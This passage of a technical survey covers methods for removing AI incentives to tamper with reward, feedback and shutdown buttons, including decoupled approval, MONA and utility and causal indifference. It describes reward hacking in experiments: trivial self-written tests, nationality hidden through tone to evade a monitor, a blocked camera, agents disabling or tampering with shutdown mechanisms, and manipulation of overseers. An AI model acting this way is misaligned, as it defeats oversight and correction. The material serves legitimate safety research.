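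The agent can still gain in another way, because a later reward function also affects what the agent does later. If the user corrects the numbers, the agent will switch to gathering diamonds, which is worse according to its current reward function. An agent that takes this change into account when planning has a reason to preserve its reward function, so in the gridworld it avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores the change plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the numbers. In the paper's layout, the user corrects this agent, which then gathers diamonds as intended.

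That good result seems to depend on where the user stands. The agent has no incentive to visit the user's cell, so if the cell were off its route, the agent would presumably keep gathering rocks.

The two kinds of agent correspond to different cuts in the diagram. An agent that plans around later changes to its reward function leaves open the path through its own later decisions. Proposition 1 closes that path by assuming that later actions respond to the baseline value of the protected variable. The agent that ignores later changes therefore matches a path-specific objective more closely. It still needs assumptions that Proposition 1 doesn't, because its cut lies between the reward function and the reward. For example, if other agents can read its reward function, the agent might change that function to convince them that it will cooperate, and then profit from their cooperation. Cutting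 the edges into the reward function would also remove that gain.

Ignoring later changes to the reward function has drawbacks. An agent that tries to preserve its reward function also protects it from accidents, and it won't spend one day moving rocks in and the next moving them out. Designers may also get one kind of agent without choosing it. The paper cites analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the agent's actual next action, plan around later changes, while Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may ignore them. The paper derives the gridworld behaviour by reasoning about optimal agents, which a trained network may only approximate.

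### Counterfactual reward functions

An agent that uses its current reward function and ignores later changes to it can't prepare for corrections it could easily predict. A counterfactual reward function lets the agent prepare for them. The designer picks a safe default policy, and the agent scores the states it actually reaches by the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed that default. This is a policy baseline, with the reward function as the protected variable.

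In the gridworld, the default might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that its reward function would favour diamonds if it followed this default, so it gathers diamonds. This method doesn't depend on a lucky layout, but it requires a good model of the user. The agent must be able to learn how the user makes corrections, and that process must work the same way in the real world and the imagined one. The calculation can also take a lot of computation.

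The agent still has an incentive to gather information. It benefits from making its actual reward function more informative about the counterfactual one, because it then knows more about what it is supposed to do. Asking the user a question would be a welcome way to do this, but the paper warns that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user instead.

The agent may also ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. Suppose the agent piles up diamonds in a doorway, and the user changes the reward function to discourage this. Under the default policy there would have been no pile to react to, so the agent ignores the change and keeps piling them up. The same rule that stops the agent from influencing its reward function can stop it from learning from the user's reaction to its behaviour.

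The paper's other proposal for letting an agent plan ahead is to treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact, which the agent can't tamper with, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. But the agent can't learn from data how feedback relates to the intended reward, because nobody observes that reward directly, so the designer has to specify the relationship. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

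### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to protect the feedback without simulating another world. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, the "query", taking long-term consequences into account. Training then makes the agent more or less likely to choose the queried action, depending on the rating.

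Suppose an agent can tidy a room, which the supervisor rates at 2, or press a button that adds 10 to any rating the agent receives, which the supervisor rates at 0. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes gets a rating of 2 for tidying and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent gets decoupled feedback and presses the button half the time. The button adds 5 on average to every rating, whichever action the query is about. Queries about tidying average 7 and queries about pressing the button average 5, so the agent learns to tidy. The difference of 2 is the same as it would be if the button had no effect on ratings.

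The proof for policy gradients, a common training method, is just as short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true rating of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

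The last term splits into two factors because the agent draws its action and its query independently. The second factor is zero because the query probabilities must still sum to one after any change to the policy, so the term vanishes and only the true ratings are left.

Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline whose default policy is the agent's own, sampled separately. The query is the action being scored, and the default is the action the agent carries out. The state of the feedback mechanism depends on the action carried out, not on the one being scored, so the objective satisfies the independence rule.

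Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback:

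| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
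| Reward the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes before decoupling. An agent trained on approval looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to look for the blocks, and it tampered only when they were on its way to the apples. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate by another 12 to 14 percentage points. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, which suggests that a rate of about 6% is accidental.

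The tampering detector caught a tampering agent it hadn't been trained with in 98% of episodes. But an agent trained to avoid the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval needs no detector, and the simulated supervisor in these tests didn't try to punish tampering.

That supervisor's ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, an advantage no human supervisor would have. A person would have to judge the long-term value of actions the agent didn't take. The proof also assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all queries by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded is good for them, which would raise the ratings of queries about persuasion but not of other queries.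 The agent would still have an incentive to take actions that raise their own ratings in this way.

### Frozen models of preferences

The recommender described at the start uses the same approach, with the user's tastes in place of a reward program. It earns reward for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a fixed baseline because the designers freeze the model after training it.

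But the frozen model's predictions can be wrong. If it overrates posts with a certain kind of headline, the recommender is rewarded for showing them whether or not anyone clicks. A reward based on real clicks would correct the mistake, but it would also restore the incentive to change users' tastes.

The fixed baseline in Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender is a version of this method. A population of recommenders learns to predict clicks, and after every ten of the 2,000 training steps the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst. This selection can favour recommenders whose past recommendations made users easier to predict, so the researchers computed the selection score with users' initial tastes. Over 100 runs, this reduced drift in users' tastes without any meaningful loss of accuracy. Users' loyalty, which the method did not protect, changed about as much as before. A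 real platform would have to estimate the initial tastes, which were available exactly in the simulation, and any errors in the estimate would affect the selection score.

### Deception as influence on another agent's decision

The protected variable can also be another agent's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies a path-specific objective to games in which one agent's choice influences another's. In a war game, the honest policy for the first agent is always to report a variable $X$. A deceptive policy reports $(X+1) \bmod 3$ whenever a second variable $Y$ equals 1, so it reports 0 when $X$ is 2 and $Y$ is 1.

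The training algorithm deletes the edge from the first agent's decision to the second agent's. It then fills in a "natural distribution" for any variable that has lost a parent, and trains the first agent in this altered game. The second agent's choice no longer depends on the first agent's report, so the first agent earns only the utility that comes directly from its report. According to the paper, the first agent will therefore learn the honest policy.

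That conclusion holds only if the direct payoff favours honesty. If the first agent cared only about the second agent's choice, every report would score the same in the altered game, so the first agent would have no incentive to tell the truth rather than lie. The cut also removes credit for informing people, which is most of the value of an assistant that answers questions.

Cutting the path can stop training from reinforcing false reports that gain an advantage by misleading someone, but a language model may produce false reports for other reasons. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, suggests a way to tell the two kinds apart, using a simulated stock trader that can choose whether to trade on inside information. Denying an illegal trade it has made protects the gains, while confessing to one it hasn't made brings no advantage. A model that favours the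 false denial much more than the false confession is probably responding to the benefit of misleading someone. If a model gives both false answers equally often, it isn't responding to that benefit, and there would be little reason to expect a path-specific objective to make it more truthful.

### How MONA removes credit for later steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. For example, an agent might write easy tests for itself and then pass them. Each step may look acceptable to whoever is rating it.

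Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the later reward it leads to. As *MONA* defines the alternative, the agent in state $s_i$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the approval isn't, so the agent can still learn to make a plan if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. Engineers can implement this by splitting each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adding the approval to the reward, and training in the usual way.

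*MONA* cites the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives only when it reviews earlier work, and doesn't describe its own method as a path-specific objective. But Sebastian Farquhar is the first author of both papers, and the two methods are closely related. Suppose a designer protected every state after the one the present action leads to directly, and gave those states the values they would have had under some default action. All later rewards would be the same whichever action the agent was considering, so they would add only a constant to the score. Dropping that constant leaves the immediate reward, which is MONA without the approval.

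Seen this way, MONA avoids the hard problems in the last two sections. The designer doesn't need to choose a default, which would affect only the constant, or estimate what would have happened in another world. But the agent loses credit for good long-term effects as well as bad ones. The overseer's approval is meant to restore credit for the good ones, and it works only as well as the overseer can foresee them.

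### Tests on language models

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in two experiments on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. Both methods used the same reward for each step, but only ordinary training passed reward from the second step back to the first.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

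After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times for an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it repeated one test and wrote a function that returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote a function that sorted the list. In ten runs of each method, MONA models earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

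The researchers' transcripts also contain a possible early sign of the problem. After 300 to 400 steps both models were writing better code, but the ordinary model's tests were already narrower. For a task about capitalising letters in each word of a text, the ordinary model tested only single words or empty inputs, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers used synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that relied on cash flow would average $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

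MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed the applicant to an English woman with the same finances, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income".

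It is less clear that the monitor taught the model to hide this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding the final decision can teach a model to pass itself hidden information, but weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor causes the hiding.

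The researchers also tried to build a third language-model experiment, in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to lead to collusion, with the models taking turns to win at very low prices. The models sometimes tried this but always went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so there was no reward hacking for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two models over long episodes.

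### Longer plans in a gridworld

A third published experiment uses a four-by-four gridworld, where the researchers can vary how far ahead the agent plans. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole.

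Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. With MONA and approval based on a policy that did the task properly, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. Random errors in the approval made this agent worse at the task, and it had to plan several steps ahead to do well. Even with large errors, at some planning distance it did the task well without blocking the camera. With no approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task, but it was less likely to block the camera than with very inaccurate approval.

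To test whether MONA worked here only because its agents never discovered the trick, the researchers started training from an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This supports the incentive explanation, since the agent had often blocked the camera and training still didn't reinforce it.

In a variant with translucent boxes, the agent had to put up to three of them in front of the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning the trick. A designer could in principle use this to choose a planning distance long enough for the task but too short for the hack, but nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack would take. Longer planning also doesn't reliably help. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead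 earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Anyone can rerun the gridworld experiments because the researchers released the code. The language-model experiments are harder to reproduce exactly because Google keeps some details of the training procedure private.

### Approval must not depend on what happens

The overseer may put a lot of effort into judging an action, but must not wait to see how it turns out. To test what happens when this condition fails, the researchers changed the loan experiment. Instead of having the overseer judge each summary, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model and scored the copy's decision. The copy never learned, so the model couldn't develop a private code with it. The model still learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy responded to tone too.

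This is another form of the independence rule from the section on baselines. The approval was supposed to replace the later outcome, but it depended on an outcome that the summary had influenced. Holding the later policy fixed removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its future self, but not its incentive to influence whoever made the decision.

*MONA* ranks several kinds of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. In another, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. The researchers expect this second kind to be better in many cases, and they say their main experiments use it.

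Overseers could also use a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders in a market on the loan decisions might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, without mentioning that the designers would object. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well. Trying out each plan in a simulator is riskier still, and a perfect simulator would give much the same incentives as ordinary training. If the overseer runs the plan in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

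### What MONA costs and which incentives it leaves

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition get less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise all of it. The researchers give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward only roughly measures what people want, a move that nobody understands might be brilliant or might exploit a mistake in the reward, and MONA keeps the agent from learning either kind.

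MONA can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval equals the value the expert would achieve after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it can pick a better action whenever one is available. With perfect approval, it would be optimal. Both results assume ideal approval, so they don't show how much a real overseer's mistakes would reduce performance.

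The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025 because they thought reward hacking was still easy enough to detect and fix. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer didn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor can leave only the failures that the monitor misses.

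This kind of training does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, without having planned this when it wrote the tests. Similarly, a chatbot can flatter its user within one reply. The designer can shorten the steps so that less can go wrong in each, but a very capable agent may still be able to do serious harm in a short step.

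The agent also has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well when it won't. Decoupled approval would help if the interference raised all ratings equally, but a misleading argument for one action raises that action's rating in particular. Finally, MONA changes only what this stage of training rewards. A language model may already have picked up habits or aims elsewhere that lead it to carry out a reward hack over several steps. MONA's objective gives it no credit for the later reward, but this doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

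## Shutdown buttons: indifference and its costs

If training leaves an unwanted strategy in place, someone must be able to stop the agent. But an agent that earns reward by finishing a task earns less if it is turned off first, so it may have a reason to interfere with the off switch. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Schlatter and colleagues in which some AI models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual reasons to resist one.

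Adjusting the reward by hand tends to replace one bad incentive with another. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. Without any adjustment, the agent refuses the request and walks on. If its designers forbid refusal, it first detours to press a button that blocks requests. If they reward it for shutting down when asked, it keeps crossing the tile until it receives a request.

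Arbital's *Utility indifference* says that designers want an agent that wants to preserve its shutdown switch but does not want to prevent or cause the switch's use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent not want to cause its use, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. Treating the switch as a protected variable addresses the wish to prevent or cause its use, but does much less to make the agent preserve the switch.

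### Compensation for being stopped

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. A sufficiently intelligent system would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the explosion. The usual way to do this is to compensate an agent for whatever it loses by being stopped.

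Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a formal version. Let $H=0$ if a person requests shutdown and $H=1$ if they don't. The agent earns an ordinary reward $R^N$ if there is no request, and a shutdown reward $R^S$ if there is one. After a request it also receives the compensation

$$f=\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H=1]-\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid H=0].$$

Its expected total is then

$$P(H{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H{=}1]+P(H{=}0)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid H{=}0]+f\big)=\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid H{=}1].$$

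The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability of a shutdown request, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. Until a request arrives, the agent plans as if it will never receive one.

The amount of compensation matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect from the point where the button can stop it onward. Such an agent may still avoid that point, or turn itself into an agent without a button, unless doing so reduces its expected reward.

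*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several techniques of this kind. Its example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everybody a wristband. One remedy is to use a policy baseline, rewarding the robot according to who would have had a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. But Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't help if people are supposed to have real control over the agent. As with the counterfactual reward functions in the last section, the agent would ignore a button press that people wouldn't have made under the default policy.

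An alternative is to base the reward on rare events that the agent can't influence or distinguish from ordinary ones. Taylor applies this to a button in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a 2016 post. With a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, a hidden random mechanism holds the button up, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, it pulls the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent earns its ordinary reward only if the mechanism holds the button up, its shutdown reward only if the mechanism pulls it down, and nothing if the button works normally.

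In the cases that count, nothing the agent does can move the button. But it never learns which case it is in, so it has to watch the button and do whatever its position calls for. Up to a constant factor, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid do(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid do(H=0)].$$

Carey and Everitt call this "causal indifference" and classify it as a path-specific objective that cuts the path from the agent's earlier decision to the request.

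### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) cuts the path by giving the agent a deliberately inaccurate model to plan with. The agent learns from the real world, which Holtman calls the "learning world". It then performs the action that would be best in a separate "planning world", where pressing the stop button has no effect on what the agent can do. The agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent a press. In the real world, once somebody has pressed the button, a separate rule replaces all the agent's actions with "do nothing", whatever it had planned.

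Holtman also describes an agent whose reward function arrives through an input terminal. At each step it can make 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or type in a new reward function that gives a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step. An ordinary planner would type in the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world, making the same cut as in agents that optimise their current reward function and ignore later changes to it. Typing in a new function then earns nothing, so the agent makes paperclips. Holtman had earlier built an agent with the same behaviour by adding compensation to its reward, but that design made it harder to see why the agent was safe.

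Indirect incentives remain. The agent might plan to threaten people until they help it make paperclips, and threats may work better if it blocks access to the stop button first. Another of Holtman's safeguards, which stops the agent if its expected score rises above a set limit, might stop the agent before it begins such a plan. The agent is indifferent only to the signal from the terminal, so it may still have an incentive to turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of scrap nearby.

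### A baseline drawn from the agent's own behaviour

Most of the baselines discussed so far are chosen by the designer. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor and Olah take the baseline from the agent's own choices. Let $B$ be the state of the button and $C$ the outcome. Suppose the agent picks its actions from a probability distribution $d$ and considers switching to another distribution $d'$. The score of $d'$ is

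$$v_d(d')=\mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big],\quad A\sim d,\;\; A'\sim d',\;\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\;\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B)).$$

One action, $A$, sets the button, and a separate action, $A'$, produces everything else. The distribution $d$ is a solution if no other distribution $d'$ scores higher when the button still behaves as it does under $d$. A solution is therefore a fixed point, where the agent's behaviour is a best response to the button presses it causes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists, and a program that finds Nash equilibria can compute one.

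The post illustrates this with an agent that has four actions. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, the utility depends on how well it shuts down:

| Action | What really happens to the button | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
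| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed, by a person | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, then make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

No single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and the agent would then do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, and the agent would then do better to shut down at once. If the agent presses the button itself, it gets 5, less than the 10 it would get by shutting down without pressing it. If it destroys the button, it gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by leaving the button alone and making paperclips.

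The only solution is a mixture of shutting down and making 10 paperclips. If the button is pressed with probability $p$, shutting down scores $10p$ and making paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. The two scores are equal when $p$ is one half, so the agent must choose each action half the time. Both actions then score 5. Destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the agent does neither.

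The agent's actual utility is always 0, even though this behaviour looks like success. Half the time it shuts down although nobody asked it to, and the rest of the time it makes paperclips and somebody presses the button. The objective gives this behaviour a score of 5 because it treats the button as independent of the action, when in fact the action determines whether the button is pressed. The agent has no incentive to provoke a press, but it does so half the time because paperclips are worth making and people react to them by pressing the button.

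The post also includes a ten-step game in which a person presses the button once there are eight paperclips. Each paperclip is worth 1 if the button is unpressed, and each step spent shut down is worth 1 if it is pressed. Commenters found that the post's solution could be beaten by an agent that makes eight paperclips, looks at the button, and then either shuts down or makes two more. They arrived at a different mixture, in which the agent makes paperclips until the button is pressed with probability 5/9 and shuts down immediately with probability 4/9. This mixture scores about 5.6 but actually earns about 1.1. Seeing the button helps because the agent now stops when somebody presses it, but its score is still far above what it earns.

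Another commenter showed that the objective can also lead an agent to waste information. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. The button is then pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and anything else is worth 0. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 2.5 on average.

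The agent can't affect the button here, so there is no manipulation to prevent. But the objective treats the button's state as independent of the coin the agent has seen. Whichever way the coin lands, a paperclip scores $3\times\tfrac12=1.5$ and a staple scores $2\times\tfrac12=1$, so the agent always makes paperclips and gets 1.5 on average. An agent like this would also ignore signs that people were about to shut it down, even though it might have used the time to finish safely.

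Removing the incentive doesn't require this loss. The coin lands before the agent acts, so a policy baseline could depend on the result without breaking the independence rule. After heads, the baseline would predict a press, and the agent would make a paperclip.

### Fixed distributions and the lottery

Armstrong's variant, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, does use such evidence. It replaces the probability of a press given the action with the probability given only the background evidence $e$, so action $a$ scores

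$$\sum_b P(b\mid e)\,\mathbb{E}[U(C)\mid b,a,e].$$

To calculate $P(b\mid e)$, the designer has to assume a distribution over the agent's actions, and here that distribution stays fixed instead of matching what the agent does. This removes the need for a fixed point, but the agent may be badly wrong about whether the button will be pressed. Taylor objected that if the assumed actions were random, people might never have a reason to press it. The real agent would then be confident that nobody would press the button and would spend no effort checking. Updating the probability as evidence comes in would help, though Taylor worried that the agent might then want to rewrite itself to keep its earlier estimate.

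Three years after the post, a commenter raised a more serious objection. The agent could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Suppose that, based on the evidence, the chance of no press is 0.9. The ticket has a one in a thousand chance of winning 1,000, ordinary work earns 10, and a press means earning nothing. Under the agent's plan, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the plan scores $0.9\times1000=900$, while work scores $0.9\times10=9$. The plan actually earns 1 on average, and the button is pressed 999 times out of 1,000. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to take control of the button, even though the probability it uses for a press never changes.

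The error is to treat the button's state as evidence about the ticket. Forcing the button to stay up would not change the odds of the lottery. Replacing "given $b$" with $do(b)$ lowers the plan's score to $0.9\times1=0.9$, so the agent goes back to work. The compensation formula above has the same weakness, because it maximises the expected reward given that there is no request. Causal indifference uses interventions, as does Taylor and Olah's objective, so this trick doesn't work on either.

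Interventions also have drawbacks, as Taylor explains with the loaded die. The agent cares only about cases in which a hidden mechanism sets the button's position, so it acts as if people's attempts to press the button had no effect on whether it goes down. It would accept a bet that people will press the button and the button will stay up, even though that almost never happens.

The agent also has a reason to prepare for people's reaction to a broken button. If they push it and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent earns its ordinary reward only when the button is stuck in the up position, which is when people would resort to bombs. It therefore gains by preventing this, for example by manipulating people psychologically. The objective removes the incentive to influence the button, but not the incentive to influence what people would do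 if the button failed. Telling people not to use bombs would remove this remaining incentive, but Taylor calls that brittle and unrealistic.

### What it takes for a button to protect someone

Even an agent that leaves the button alone may be dangerous, if the person in charge doesn't know when to press it. Carey and Everitt set out to define what would be enough. Carey later used the name "shutdown games" for their models in Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Each contains the path

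$$D_1\dashrightarrow H\dashrightarrow D_2\dashrightarrow S\dashrightarrow U.$$

The agent makes a decision $D_1$, which may affect the person's request $H$. It then decides at $D_2$ how to respond. $S=0$ means that the agent and any other agents it has created have shut down. $U$ is the person's utility, where 0 is neutral. $S$ is separate from $D_2$ because an agent that has already made copies of itself may be unable to shut everything down, even if it tries.

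Three conditions together make the agent safe for this person:

- **Obedience:** a request always leads to shutdown, $P(S=0\mid do(H=0))=1$.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the agent continued.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the person below the neutral level on average, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge0$.

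The conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, and an obedient agent complies. At all other times, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the agent had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable. A vigilant person might never switch off a system that ran the electricity network, however badly it behaved, because switching it off would be worse.

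The guarantee still allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person could reasonably let it continue, since the net effect is good.

Both kinds of indifference give the agent a large penalty for failing to shut down after a request, but they differ in how well the agent prepares for one:

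| Condition | Utility indifference (compensation) | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | For requests that actually occur, if earlier actions left the agent able to obey | For any request, if some policy can obey |
| Vigilance | Has to be assumed | Has to be assumed |
| Caution | Has to be assumed | Has to be assumed |

With compensation, the agent plans its first decision as if no shutdown request will come. It may therefore create helpers that nobody can shut down, and discover the problem only when a request arrives. A causally indifferent agent scores its first decision partly in a world where the request comes, so it avoids creating such helpers.

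Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the person well informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person wants the agent to shut down half the time, but may fail to ask if the agent manipulates them. The manipulative action also brings the agent some reward apart from its effect on the request. Both kinds of agent therefore take it and manipulate the person as a side effect, even though they have no incentive to influence the request. Both then obey every request they receive, yet the person's expected utility is $-\tfrac14$, worse than the 0 they would get from an agent that always shut down.

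Carey and Everitt also propose maximising reward subject to all three conditions. This gives the guarantee whenever some policy can meet them. However, vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility, and a designer who could specify that would have much less need for a shutdown button. For now, Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits to help the person stay vigilant, and penalising large or irreversible effects to encourage caution.

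### No motive to keep the button working

Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least to tell its programmers. Indifference gives it no reason to do either. Suppose a button sends a signal along a wire to a program that shuts the agent down. If the protected variable is the signal the program receives, a causally indifferent agent has a reason to maintain the program, because its score drops if it fails to shut down after a signal. It has no reason to repair the wire, and might even use it for spare parts, because its score is calculated as if its actions can't affect whether the signal arrives.

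The designer can improve on this by protecting the person's decision to press the button instead. The wire then lies between the decision and the shutdown, so the agent has a reason to keep it intact. The agent still has no reason to help the person decide well. If the designer uses compensation instead of causal indifference, the agent has no reason to maintain even the shutdown program, because before a shutdown request it plans as if the program will never run.

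Some later proposals give the agent a separate motive not to interfere with shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several objectives in strict order, with the agent's ordinary task last. A higher-ranked objective requires the agent to leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged, so it is not allowed to damage the button even when doing so would help with the task.

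Hudson's method lets the agent refuse any request without lowering its score. The method scores each action as though the agent were going to refuse, then adds a small bonus for choosing to accept. Suppose walking straight to the target is worth 10 and making a detour to disable the button first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent scores highest, at 10.1, by walking straight there and accepting any request. It receives the bonus whether or not a request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also has no reason to disable the button, because the detour lowers its score. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage ways of blocking requests that leave the score unchanged, so designers must make sure that interfering with the channel that carries requests always lowers the score at least slightly.

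## Incentives that remain after the path is cut

An agent that gains nothing by influencing its shutdown button can still gain by influencing anything else that raises its score. Proposition 1 applies only to the variables the designer chose to protect, in the causal diagram the designer drew, and only if the agent is optimal under the new score. Incentives can remain outside those limits.

### Loyalty, money and other permitted means

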